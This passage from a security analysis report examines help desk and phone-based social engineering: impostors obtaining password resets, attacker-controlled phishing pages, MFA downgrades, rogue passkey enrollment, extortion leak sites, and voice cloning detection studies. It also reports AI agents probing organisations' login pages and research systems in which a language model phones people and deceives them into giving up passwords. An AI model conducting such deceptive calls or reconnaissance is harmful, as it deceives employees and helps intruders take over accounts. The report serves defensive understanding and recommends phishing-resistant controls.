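The intruders in these cases wanted source code or a ransom, but the same kind of help desk call is also used to steal salaries. *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes a group that Okta has tracked as O-UNC-034 since August 2025. Its members call a company's help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a password reset. They then enroll their own MFA method, open payroll applications such as Workday or ADP, and change the employee's bank details so that the next salary goes to them.

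The targets include schools, manufacturers, retailers and healthcare companies. Diallo doesn't say how many victims there were, how much money was stolen in total, or what the help desks asked the callers. The second weakness he identifies is that after the reset, the caller could register a new login device or change the security questions without further verification.

The payroll thieves can target any employee with a salary, not only administrators, and a successful call may earn them just one month's pay. If criminals find that worthwhile, the calls must take little effort. The accounts they take over also give access to the company's email, documents and customer records through SSO, and Diallo warns that the thieves could steal those too.

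### What the cases have in common

The known cases are not a fair sample of all attacks. The public heard about them because a victim sued, an executive testified or the attackers talked. Norman told MPs he had reason to believe that two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. Nobody publishes records of the calls that help desks turned away, so we can't tell from these cases how often the method fails.

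| Case | Date | Check that failed | What was taken or lost | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Arts | 2021 | IT support apparently trusted a logged-in chat account | Game source code and development tools | Hackers' account to Vice; EA confirmed the outline |
| LAPSUS$ victims | 2021–2022 | Recovery questions | Source code and internal data, by several methods | Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board |
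| Clorox | August 2023 | Agent allegedly skipped the identity check | $380 million in claimed losses | Clorox's lawsuit; Cognizant denies responsibility |
| Marks & Spencer | April 2025 | Not public; involved a third party | About £300 million in profit, before insurance | Chairman's testimony |
| Co-op | April 2025 | Security questions | Members' personal details | Executives' testimony |
| Payroll thefts | From August 2025 | Caller check, not described; no further check before enrollment | Employees' salaries | Diallo |

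The clearest pattern is weak identity checks. The LAPSUS$ callers and the Co-op intruders answered questions about the employee they were impersonating. Clorox's help desk agents allegedly skipped their check, which also relied on facts an outsider could collect. Where the check is known, no intruder had to show a photo ID or answer a callback to the employee's number on file.

Outsourced support was involved in the attacks on Clorox and Caesars, and perhaps M&S. This is weak evidence that outsourcing raises the risk, because so many large companies outsource their help desks that several victims would have done so by chance. The Cyber Safety Review Board's interviews are a better reason for concern. They show that some clients did not know how well their outsourcers were protected and had few ways to hold them to account.

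Help desk calls did the most damage when they led to resets of privileged accounts. LAPSUS$ asked for such resets, and in the summer of 2023 callers got help desks to remove MFA from administrators' Okta accounts. Okta advised removing help desks' access to such accounts, but that would not have helped EA, where the intruders seem to have reached the source code from an ordinary employee's account.

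## How did attackers adapt when companies adopted stronger logins?

A security key stops an intruder who has only an employee's password, but it does little against one who gets their own key added to the account. Help desk agents have made that possible by resetting logins for impostors. Since 2025 several groups have reached the same result by calling employees directly, posing as IT support, and persuading them to approve a password reset, or a login that the attacker then uses to enroll a new device.

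The main change is in what fake IT callers ask employees to do. According to Okta, until 2025 the largest share of the social engineering it saw came from people posing as IT support to collect passwords and one-time codes on fake login pages. That attack fails at a company that accepts only phishing-resistant authenticators. Over the year to July 2026, Okta saw a growing number of attackers trick employees into approving enrollments and password resets.

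Help desk impersonation also continued, as in the Co-op breach and the payroll thefts of 2025. But attackers have an advantage when they call employees instead. A company can send every reset request through a few trained agents who follow a strict procedure, but it can't handle every call to an employee that way.

### The groups Okta tracks

Okta gives a label beginning with O-UNC to each cluster of activity that seems to come from the same people. In July 2026 it listed six clusters, from oldest to newest, to illustrate the change.

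| Okta's label | Process abused | Method |
|---|---|---|
| O-UNC-025 | Passkey enrollment | Poses as the company's security team and sends employees to a fake page for setting up a passkey |
| O-UNC-028 | Password reset | Poses as the help desk, then uses a fake login page or gets the employee to authorize an application the attacker controls |
| O-UNC-045 | Enrollment of a passkey or authenticator app | Calls as the help desk and sends the employee to a fake login page |
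| O-UNC-053 | Password reset | Poses as the help desk and claims that a reset is urgent |
| O-UNC-066 | Passkey enrollment | Calls as IT, steals the login and enrolls the attacker's own passkey |
| O-UNC-067 | Password reset | Starts a genuine reset during the call and gets the employee to approve it |

All six clusters pose as the employee's own company. Okta chose them to make a point about employees, so the list doesn't show that attackers have given up on help desks. It omits the payroll thieves Okta tracks as O-UNC-034, who call help desks.

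### A caller who steers the login page

Many older phishing pages collected whatever the employee typed and showed everyone the same steps. In newer attacks, a person controls the page while a caller talks to the employee. The attacker enters the stolen password at the real login page, sees which second form of verification the company requires, and changes the fake page to match. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* concludes that this can defeat any form of multi-factor authentication that is not phishing-resistant.

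Attackers found a way around number matching, in which an employee types a number from the login screen into an app. Companies adopted it to stop people from approving prompts they had not caused. In this attack, the employee thinks the prompt belongs to their own login, and the attacker gives them the right number.

Okta's *Threat Intelligence* (2026), a series of posts by the company's researchers, describes one such operation, which runs on a web service called Work Panel. At least one cluster, O-UNC-045, has used the service. Callers find employees by job title in a commercial contact directory and phone them, while a manager watches the fake pages and receives the passwords and codes. Because the callers never see these credentials and so can't steal them, the people running the operation can hire strangers, pay them for each successful capture and replace them easily. Okta thinks the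 software's author probably built it with substantial help from AI tools.

Scattered Spider's members needed to be good on the phone and know how to use the access they gained. Work Panel lets an operator buy the phone skills separately, which probably makes these campaigns easier to start.

Attackers use these calls to get past login policies that accept codes or push approvals. Requiring a phishing-resistant authenticator for every application stops the attack.

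One group, O-UNC-066, appears to use the steered page to enroll its own passkey. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) reports that since April 2026 the group has called employees and told them they must register a new passkey. The request is believable because Microsoft has let administrators prompt staff to do this since May 2026. While the employee works through a fake Microsoft enrollment process that creates no passkey, the attacker can use the stolen password and code to register a passkey in the real account.

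Microsoft then emails the employee a genuine notice that someone has added a passkey. Such a notice would normally expose the intruder, but this employee is expecting one. The attacker can also give the passkey a harmless-looking name.

Bordjiba worked much of this out from the fake site's code, which is good evidence of what the group was trying to do but weaker evidence of how often it succeeded. He considers the passkey takeover likely, but Okta had not directly observed any compromised Microsoft accounts. The site did not handle companies whose Microsoft logins go through another identity provider, such as Okta.

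A passkey enrolled this way would still work after the usual response to a stolen password. Maggie McDaniel of the security firm iCounter points out in SC Media's *okta warns of vishing scheme that extorts data* that many recovery plans assume a new password and session token are enough. Responders also have to look for login devices that the employee doesn't recognize. A company can prevent the enrollment by requiring an existing phishing-resistant authenticator before anyone adds another.

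### Talking an employee out of a security key

Many employees who have a security key can still log in with something weaker, such as a code from an app. The key won't work on a fake site, so the attacker gives the employee a reason to use the code instead. Okta calls this an MFA downgrade. Since August 2026, Okta has seen a phishing site that displays a notice that the employee's YubiKey may need to be registered again. If the employee enters a password and code, the attacker logs in before the code expires, enrolls their own devices and deactivates those already enrolled.

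Attackers were trying to get employees to stop using stronger logins before this site existed. In 2023 some sent text messages asking employees to remove their security keys. In mid-2025 others used Slack messages to tell employees to avoid FastPass, Okta's phishing-resistant login method.

Okta, which sells a strong authenticator, argues that attackers would not bother with these excuses if such authenticators didn't work. The argument is sound. The excuses also show that handing out security keys is not enough. According to Okta's *Threat actors*, a downgrade is possible only if the employee has a weaker method enrolled and the company's policy doesn't require phishing resistance.

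As with the steered page, the remedy is a sign-in policy that does not let users switch to a weaker method. An employee who loses their only key then cannot fall back on a code and has to go through account recovery, so a company that adopts this policy without giving staff a second key or passkey will send more people to its help desk.

### Starting a real reset during the call

O-UNC-067 has been active since at least June 2026, and none of its attacks that Okta had seen by July used a fake login page. It looks for companies that let employees reset a forgotten password from the public login page and that accept a code or push approval as proof of identity. A caller starts the reset while on the phone with an employee, then persuades them to share the code or approve the request.

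An employee who has learned to check web addresses won't find anything wrong, because the company's real system sent the prompt. The reset policy fails because it treats an approval as proof that the employee asked for the reset.

Okta suggests adding a second check or accepting resets only from trusted networks, but expects these measures to stop only opportunists. An attacker who starts the reset can choose among the available checks and will pick the weakest. To stop the attack, a company can use an account management policy (Okta's name for the rules on changing a login) to require a phishing-resistant authenticator for both recovery and enrollment. If employees have such authenticators on two devices, the company can also remove the "forgot password" link from its login page.

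Attackers can now search for weak reset pages on a large scale. In autumn 2026, Okta found AI agents probing the login systems of hundreds of organisations, with some attacks running for more than 390 hours. The operators used the agents to try lists of known usernames on sign-up, login and recovery pages and learn how each organisation checks its users. Microsoft attributes part of the activity to a group aligned with the Chinese state. Okta doesn't connect the attacks to O-UNC-067, but the agents collect the kind of information O-UNC-067's callers need.

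### From Salesforce to SSO

In the best-known campaign of 2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to connect an altered version of a Salesforce data tool to their company's Salesforce account, then used it to copy the customer records stored there. Because employees connected the tool themselves, the attackers did not have to get past the login. Google described the group, which it calls UNC6040, in June 2025 and later became a victim itself.

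In this attack the employee can log in to the real Salesforce site with a security key, so the key offers no protection. The attack works because the company's rules let the employee connect an outside application. A company can stop it by letting staff connect only applications that an administrator has approved.

In January 2026 attention moved to single sign-on (SSO) accounts. Callers posing as IT support captured Okta passwords and one-time codes from employees of companies that use Okta. TechInformed's *hackers exploit vishing to bypass mfa at okta* covers these calls, which targeted Okta's customers rather than Okta itself. Reporters linked the calls to ShinyHunters, an extortion group that published stolen data on a leak site to pressure victims.

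Okta later found firmer evidence linking ShinyHunters to one group of callers, O-UNC-053, which has been registering look-alike domains for its targets since March 2026. *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (Markovic, 2026) reports that between March and September, the group's victims appeared on the ShinyHunters site one to 28 days after it had registered domains to target them. Okta thinks this indicates a significant relationship, possibly an agreement, but that the site almost certainly published other groups' victims too. The ShinyHunters name on a leak site therefore doesn't establish who made the calls.

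Other groups use similar methods. The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) compares O-UNC-053 with O-UNC-066 and a separate cluster, UNC6671, because all three use phishing sites that capture passwords and MFA codes. The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft and Extortion* (2026) reports that another group, PREY-0058, posed as IT support in calls to executives and stole session tokens to reach their Microsoft 365 data.

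### ReliaQuest: the login failed and the device check held

On 22 August 2026 the callers targeted ReliaQuest, a security company that had been investigating ShinyHunters. They phoned several employees, impersonating a named member of the company's security staff, and directed them to a fake SSO page. *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that one employee entered a password and approved a push notification, which gave the attackers a brief session on the company's identity dashboard.

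ReliaQuest's login policy let the attackers log in because it accepted a push approval. ReliaQuest says they then tried to open its applications and failed, because it allows access only from its own devices. The company ended their sessions, expired the password and reset every authentication factor on the account.

The attackers described the incident differently. A member of ShinyHunters posted what looked like screenshots of ReliaQuest's Okta dashboard, and the images later appeared on a linked leak site. SOCRadar, another security firm, judged that the posts did not substantiate a breach of ReliaQuest's networks. ReliaQuest had a commercial interest in playing the incident down, but it acknowledges that the attackers saw the dashboard, and nothing they published contradicts its account.

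### INCEPTION and the disputed change of name

The ShinyHunters site shut down after police arrested two alleged affiliates on 15 and 29 September 2026. According to Markovic, O-UNC-053 was still creating new phishing domains in October and into November, although it had no known site to list its victims on. A new leak site called INCEPTION appeared on 16 November and listed organisations for which the group had registered domains six to 19 days earlier.

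Okta concluded that O-UNC-053 had "very likely" (a probability of 80 to 95% on its researchers' scale) changed its brand, since the group's infrastructure and methods stayed the same. But Okta doesn't claim that O-UNC-053 runs INCEPTION, and says the group may only be working with whoever does. The gang denies the link, according to *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO* (Reyes, 2026).

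The denial is weak evidence, because extortionists have reasons to hide their past. The timing of the listings is better evidence, though it would be much the same whether O-UNC-053 ran the site or only supplied it. ShinyHunters' future is also unclear. A claim that the group had returned on another new site remained unverified on 25 November, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site*.

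Within five days, INCEPTION had claimed at least seven large companies as victims, including PepsiCo and the chipmaker AMD. The security firm ReversingLabs, which traced the site to calls aimed at SSO accounts, stressed that nobody had verified these claims.

ReversingLabs has fairly strong evidence that the attackers used the phone. None of the campaign's legal-themed domains, such as a company's name followed by "legal", was set up to handle email. The attackers had also matched at least one fake page to a target that did not use Okta's login, so they had probably checked each company's system before calling.

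### How common are these attacks?

Nobody publishes a count of how often such calls are made or succeed. The closest figures come from Okta, which warns customers when it finds a suspicious domain or sees a user interact with an attacker's site. It sent 736 of these notifications in July 2026. On 9 July, Okta reported that one in five of its notifications over the previous month concerned phishing domains with "passkey" in their names. If that share held through July, about 150 of that month's notifications concerned such domains.

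These figures count warnings, including some about attacks that had not yet begun. They also leave out attacks that need no fake site. O-UNC-067's callers trigger a genuine reset, and an impostor who phones the help desk needs no domain. A company that judged its risk from domain warnings would see many fake login pages and hardly any of the help desk impersonation described earlier.

Results also vary by source. Okta checked the malicious domains and addresses it had confirmed against VirusTotal, which combines findings from many security companies, and found that 83% had not been flagged by any other source when it warned its customers. Palo Alto Networks, using its own data, counted more than 70 legal-themed domains between October and late November 2026.

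Security companies mostly have data on their own customers, and Okta notifies only organisations that use its products. Mandiant's annual report draws on intrusions its consultants investigate, while Verizon's combines cases from many contributing organisations. Mandiant and Verizon count intrusions and breaches, while Okta counts warnings, so their figures can't be compared directly with Okta's.

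*AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says* (Geller, 2026) reports that Okta published data in October 2026 on how often different kinds of account takeover occur and argued that AI should not fundamentally change how companies manage identity. Okta also has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells identity products, but the attacks described here support it.

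Stronger logins are spreading, but many companies still depend on weaker ones. Okta's *Why basic MFA isn't enough to defeat modern phishing* (2026) reports that the adoption rate of phishing-resistant authenticators rose 63% from 2024, but a relative increase can still leave most users on weaker methods. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by Okta and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, in which 43% of security professionals still logged in to work with passwords, although 87% knew about passkeys.

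This helps explain why attackers still use the older attack alongside the newer ones. O-UNC-053's phishing site can't get past passkeys or FastPass, yet Okta found the group still taking over accounts and stealing data in November 2026.

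## How much does voice cloning add?

At Clorox, callers allegedly got logins reset just by asking, and at Co-op the intruders answered security questions. Neither company has reported that the caller sounded like the employee. An intruder could also imitate the employee's voice with voice cloning, software that produces speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. This would help more on a call to a manager or close colleague, who knows the employee's voice, than on a call to a help desk agent who has never spoken to the employee.

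### From a recording to a live call

Voice cloning software comes in two main kinds. Text-to-speech software reads typed text aloud in the chosen voice. Voice conversion software changes the caller's voice to the chosen one as they talk, keeping their words, pauses and emphasis.

*Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* describes a voice conversion system that Alobera, López and Lasa built at the security firm NCC Group and made public in September 2025. The software separates what the speaker says from the features that identify the speaker, then rebuilds the same words with the target's vocal features and turns the result into sound. To make it imitate a particular person, the researchers adjusted a general model with recordings of that person.

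Cloned voices used to be hard to use in live conversation. A caller with text-to-speech software could play prepared sentences, which fail as soon as the other person asks something unexpected, or type each reply, which leaves an unnatural pause. Voice conversion avoids both problems, and *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports that the fastest systems now delay speech by less than a tenth of a second. The converted speech keeps traces of the caller's real voice, which could help investigators identify the caller.

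Estimates of how much audio a clone needs run from seconds to minutes. NCC Group used about five minutes. Commercial services ask for less because they feed a short sample to a general model without adjusting the model first. In *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*, Page (2026) quotes security consultant Jessica Barker as saying that 12 seconds, or even five, is enough. Barker gave no test results for those figures, but the experiments below also produced convincing clones from short samples. NCC Group found enough audio of senior staff on corporate blogs and social media, but an engineer who has never given a talk is harder to clone.

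NCC Group's system ran on a laptop with a modest graphics chip and took a few hours to train. In tests that clients had commissioned, the company's staff used cloned voices to get passwords reset and email addresses changed. The attempts worked because employees wrongly judged that a familiar voice belonged to its owner.

These tests show that the method can work, but not how much the clone contributed. NCC Group could also make a familiar number appear on the victim's phone, and a specialist had studied the target's way of speaking and the company's internal processes. The firm sells such tests and did not say how many failed. Criminals may have been slower to adopt live cloning. *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work*, a 2025 press article, quotes the security firm Group-IB's view that the use of live cloning in real attacks "remains limited".

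### Can listeners tell a clone from a person?

In 2023, Mai and colleagues ran an early large test of whether listeners could detect fake speech in English and Mandarin. Listeners spotted the fakes about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The experiment used one speaker per language and software weaker than the commercial services that followed.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States. They played clips one at a time to 300 listeners, who judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, though the listeners didn't know the proportion.

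Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments with 50 British residents in each. They compared 40 real voices with clones of the same people and with generic AI voices. Listeners could usually tell the generic voices from real ones. In the experiment that mixed only clones and real voices, they judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant.

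The largest of these experiments was an online game. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments on fakes from 138 systems and on real recordings, and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021.

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes judged correctly | Real voices judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
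| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, generic voices and real voices | 50 | 30% of clones | 72% |
| Online game, 2021 | 472 | 73% | 73% |
| Müller and Choong, online game, 2026 | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

A listener who guessed would get about half right. Listeners appear to do best in the 2026 game, but its fakes include older systems that are easier to detect. Against commercial services alone, players got 61% right, the same as Barrington's listeners. Lavan's team removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, including some cues that might have identified a real human. None of these studies tested calls over an ordinary phone line.

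The change in the last column matters most for a help desk. Players in 2026 were about as good at spotting fakes as players in 2021, but they mistook more real voices for fakes. An agent who judged callers as the 2026 players judged voices would doubt more than a third of genuine employees. Help desk agents would probably be less suspicious, because the players knew to expect fakes and about half the voices they heard were fake.

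Professional experience doesn't remove the trade-off between missing synthetic voices and flagging real ones. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), two forensic voice examiners caught 94% of the English sentences generated by an older system but 65% of those from ElevenLabs. In a Czech test, one examiner classified every genuine sentence correctly but missed most of the ElevenLabs sentences, while the other caught all the ElevenLabs sentences but called most of the genuine ones synthetic. The percentages are rough because there were only two examiners and 16 sentences per condition.

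AI voices may be even harder to tell from human ones in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard AI voices and hired speakers read the same scam scripts. They identified which were AI and which were human correctly 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. But the clips came from only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general.

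Training people to detect cloned voices has helped a little or not at all. In Müller and Choong's game, which told players the answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but did not improve their answers. A company could therefore expect little benefit from teaching its help desk to listen for clones.

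### Recognizing one person's voice

An agent who can't tell that a voice is artificial might still notice that it is the wrong person's. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 304 listeners, who heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They did not tell these listeners that some voices might be artificial. The typical (median) listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

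Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a larger version with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures. Their listeners were harder to convince:

| What the listener heard after a real recording | Share of answers "same person" |
|---|---|
| The same person in another real recording | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A different person of the same gender, age group and accent group | 26% |

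The two studies' results probably differ because Tang and Groh took their recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different, while Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for one project. Help desk calls are more like the interviews and podcasts, since the same person may call from a car one month and a kitchen the next.

By these figures, a clone is accepted as the employee much more often than an impostor with a similar voice, and almost as often as the real employee. But the listeners had heard the real voice seconds earlier, and a help desk agent usually has no recording to compare. An agent who had one would still turn away nearly a third of genuine callers, so comparing voices by ear would be a bad check even without cloning.

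Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a voice clone, although earlier research found that familiarity makes voice recognition more accurate. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and identified it correctly only 37% of the time.

### Callers with no human on the line

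Software can also replace the caller. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) presents ViKing, a system in which a language model decided what to say and a text-to-speech service spoke it in a stock voice that did not imitate a particular person.

The researchers paid 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls from the system, one of which was an attempt to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password. The four groups of 60 received progressively stronger warnings about giving information to callers.

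Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) disclosed what the caller wanted. The share was 77% in the group with no warning and 33% in the group that had heard that callers had already deceived the company's staff. When the system posed as the company's own IT specialist and asked for the password, 35 of 80 participants gave it. In these cases of IT support impersonation, the control that failed was the participant's willingness to keep a password secret from a colleague.

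Unlike help desk agents, the paid volunteers were protecting made-up data, had no job to lose and had practised the role for only a few minutes. They had also agreed in advance to take part in studies that might deceive them. A real agent has a procedure to follow and tools for checking an employee's record, and should do better, but is also under pressure to close calls quickly, while the volunteers had only three to handle. The 33% figure therefore doesn't show how often a help desk would fail. The fall from 77% to 33% is more useful because it suggests that clear instructions about what not to do help even inexperienced people. Of the 116 who disclosed nothing, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email.

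A larger successor, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), asked 4,100 American adults to judge recordings or transcripts of scam calls and say whether they thought they would comply. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might. The figure reached 36% for a call that used a cloned voice to impersonate the participant's supposed sister in distress. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else, including how human the voice sounded.

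Nobody in that experiment spoke to a caller, and people may misjudge how they would behave. But ViKing got passwords with a stock voice, so both experiments suggest that a good reason for the call matters more than a perfect imitation.

Automation mainly makes the calls cheaper. Figueiredo's team estimated that a successful ViKing call costs between $0.50 and $1.16. Heiding's team calculated that scammers would lose money if they hired human callers at American wages, but would make a small profit with several of the AI models.

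Those figures cover scams on the public, where each success earns little. Intruders who might collect $15 million from a casino can afford a human caller, so cheaper calls change little for them. Payroll thieves, whose reward may be one month's salary, have more to gain. So do operations such as Work Panel, which pay strangers for each captured login and could replace some of those people with software. An automated caller that rang the same help desk hundreds of times would stand out in the desk's records, so I expect cheap calls to spread across many companies before they become frequent at any one.

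### Which incidents involved a clone?

Victims and reporters often conclude that a call used voice cloning because of how it sounded. In the listening experiments, people regularly mistook real voices for artificial ones, which is a reason to doubt such reports. An analysed recording, or an admission by the person who made the clone, is better evidence.

By that standard, the clearest case is a January 2024 robocall in President Biden's voice that told Democratic voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. It reached an estimated tens of thousands of them. Barrington and colleagues recount that a consultant paid a magician $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs and was later fined $6 million. The call played a recorded message, so the cloned voice didn't have to hold a conversation.

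Early the same year, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with people who appeared to be his chief financial officer and other colleagues. The worker relied on payment approval from people he recognized on screen, and that control failed. This is the best-known example of fraudsters deceiving an employee with faked colleagues.

Two cases are closer to the attacks on help desks and SSO accounts:

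- Retool, a software company, reported that an intruder got in on 27 August 2023 by texting employees a link to a fake login page and then phoning one who had used it. The caller posed as a member of the IT team, and the employee read out an extra login code. Retool wrote that the caller had cloned a real colleague's voice, but it published no recording or analysis. The control that failed was a code that an employee could read out, and it would have failed with any plausible voice.
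- LastPass, which makes a password manager, reported in April 2024 that an employee had received calls, texts and at least one voicemail in an imitation of its chief executive's voice. The messages came through WhatsApp, which the company did not use for such contact, and the employee reported them. Because there was a voicemail, LastPass had something to examine, so its claim is stronger than Retool's. The attack failed.

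Avatier's *Deepfake voice* recounts a May 2025 FBI warning that people were impersonating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages to gain access to personal accounts. The FBI described the voices as AI-generated, so this use of synthetic speech is confirmed, but again they arrived as messages rather than in live calls.

The reports from 2026 are weaker evidence. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a family scam, and a frightened parent's belief that she heard her daughter doesn't prove that the voice was cloned. *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) covers phone campaigns against hedge funds and banks, but such campaigns don't need clones. The groups that Okta tracks have run them by posing as IT staff whom the employee has never met.

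Surveys have the same weakness. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of security chiefs said they had seen at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake (AI-made audio or video of a person) in the past year. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports this figure under a headline that mentions only voice calls, but the figure also covers video. The answers were the security chiefs' own impressions, and one minor attempt would count the same as a serious breach.

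None of these cases involved a criminal getting a reset by calling a help desk. In this record, callers using cloned voices obtained resets only in NCC Group's own tests.

### Where a clone would get past a check

The breaches already described are some evidence that voice cloning has not transformed the threat. None of the companies that LAPSUS$ or Scattered Spider breached has reported a cloned voice, and the hackers who breached Electronic Arts did not need to speak to anyone. A help desk agent at a large company learns nothing from a stranger's voice except perhaps age, gender and accent, and intruders can match those by choosing a suitable person to make the call.

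Cloning matters much more where a company uses the caller's voice to verify identity. Tang and Groh expect that a bank's voice login, trained to match recordings to a customer, would probably accept clones, including some that human listeners would reject, though they did not test a bank's system. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that a voice was never a unique biometric imprint. A help desk that identifies employees by voice should treat that check as broken.

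Checks that depend on a colleague are also vulnerable to voice cloning. If a help desk resets a login when the employee's manager vouches for them by phone, an intruder can use the employee's voice to ask the manager to vouch, or use the manager's voice to vouch to the help desk directly. At DEPT, where the manager has to open a ticket, a cloned voice alone would not be enough. A callback to the number on file doesn't rely on the voice either.

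How much voice cloning adds also depends on company size. In a firm of a few hundred people, the help desk may know many employees by voice and treat that as sufficient proof of identity. Cloning removes that protection, but large firms lack it anyway, and some frontier AI developers have grown that large. These developers' best-known researchers also give talks and interviews, so intruders can find plenty of audio of the people whose accounts would be most useful.

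The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had earlier predicted that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones. On 24 November 2026, according to CyberScoop, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That judgment was about automated hacking in general, so it is only indirect evidence about phone calls. Okta had reached a similar conclusion about identity in October.

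This evidence suggests that voice cloning adds modest risk for a large company whose help desk already doesn't use the caller's voice to verify identity, but serious risk for a company that relies on people recognizing each other's voices.

### Would a clone detector help?

Software is better than people at spotting artificial speech. The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, though its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer kinds of system, and such detectors often do worse on systems that were not in their training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company buys a detector for a help desk that receives 20,000 calls a year, 10 of them from fraudsters using cloned voices. The detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 5% of genuine callers.

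$$\text{true alarms} = 10 \times 0.90 = 9$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 19{,}990 \times 0.05 \approx 1{,}000$$

The help desk would get about 1,009 alarms a year, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. Fraudulent calls are so rare that even a small error rate on genuine calls produces far more false alarms than real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one genuine caller in 2,200.

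Agents who see a hundred false alarms for each real one will soon learn to ignore them. The company could avoid that by having each alarm trigger a stronger identity check instead of a refusal. A thousand extra checks a year is about four per working day, which a large help desk could manage. Some of the people inconvenienced would have a good reason for sounding artificial, such as an employee who can no longer speak and uses a synthetic version of their old voice.

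The larger problem is that the detector is built to flag cloned voices, so it would usually miss fraudulent callers who use their own. If only two of the ten fraudulent callers used a clone, it would catch one or two of the ten and still raise about 1,000 false alarms. The intruders at Clorox would probably have passed. Requiring the stronger check for every reset would cover all ten callers.

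## Have AI developers been breached this way?

No frontier AI developer has publicly confirmed that its help desk reset a login for an impostor, and there is no publicly known case of an intruder reaching a developer's model weights through such a reset. The confirmed cases of social engineering are smaller. A group whose callers pose as IT support copied data from one of Google's customer databases, and a phishing text to a supplier exposed details of OpenAI's customers. LAPSUS$, an extortion group that sometimes called help desks, broke into Microsoft and Nvidia, but neither company has explained how the group got in.

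### Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022

In March 2022 LAPSUS$ announced that it had copied portions of Microsoft's source code. Microsoft confirmed that the group had taken over one account with limited access, and found that no customer code or data was involved. Its security team was already investigating the account, and the announcement led the team to step in while the intruders were still active.

Microsoft wrote only that the methods matched those it had described for the group in general. Help desk calls were one of those methods, but Microsoft described the group using them once it was already inside a network and wanted a privileged account. A help desk call is therefore a less likely explanation for the loss of an account with limited access.

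Microsoft played down the theft, saying its security does not depend on keeping its code secret. An AI developer could not say that about its weights or unpublished training methods.

Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most frontier models, noticed intruders on 23 February 2022. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022), the company said they had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking it. It found no ransomware, and its operations continued. *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry on the leak-checking site Have I Been Pwned, reports that the leak held more than 70,000 employee email addresses and password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords. Hackers recovered many of the passwords by testing guesses against the hashes, then passed them around.

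The best clue to how LAPSUS$ breached Nvidia is a complaint the group posted on Telegram, quoted by Security Affairs (2022). The group claimed that Nvidia had retaliated by encrypting the group's copy of the stolen data. It said a computer must be enrolled in Nvidia's device management system to use the staff network connection, and that Nvidia had used this link to reach one of the group's virtual machines.

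If that is true, the intruders had enrolled their own machine as an Nvidia device, so Nvidia's control over device enrollment failed. Microsoft saw the group do the same at other organizations to satisfy their login rules. In 2026 ReliaQuest's device check stopped intruders who had a valid login, but such a check works only if the company controls who can add a device. The Nvidia account comes from the group itself and doesn't explain how the group first got an employee's login.

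### Google's customer database, 2025

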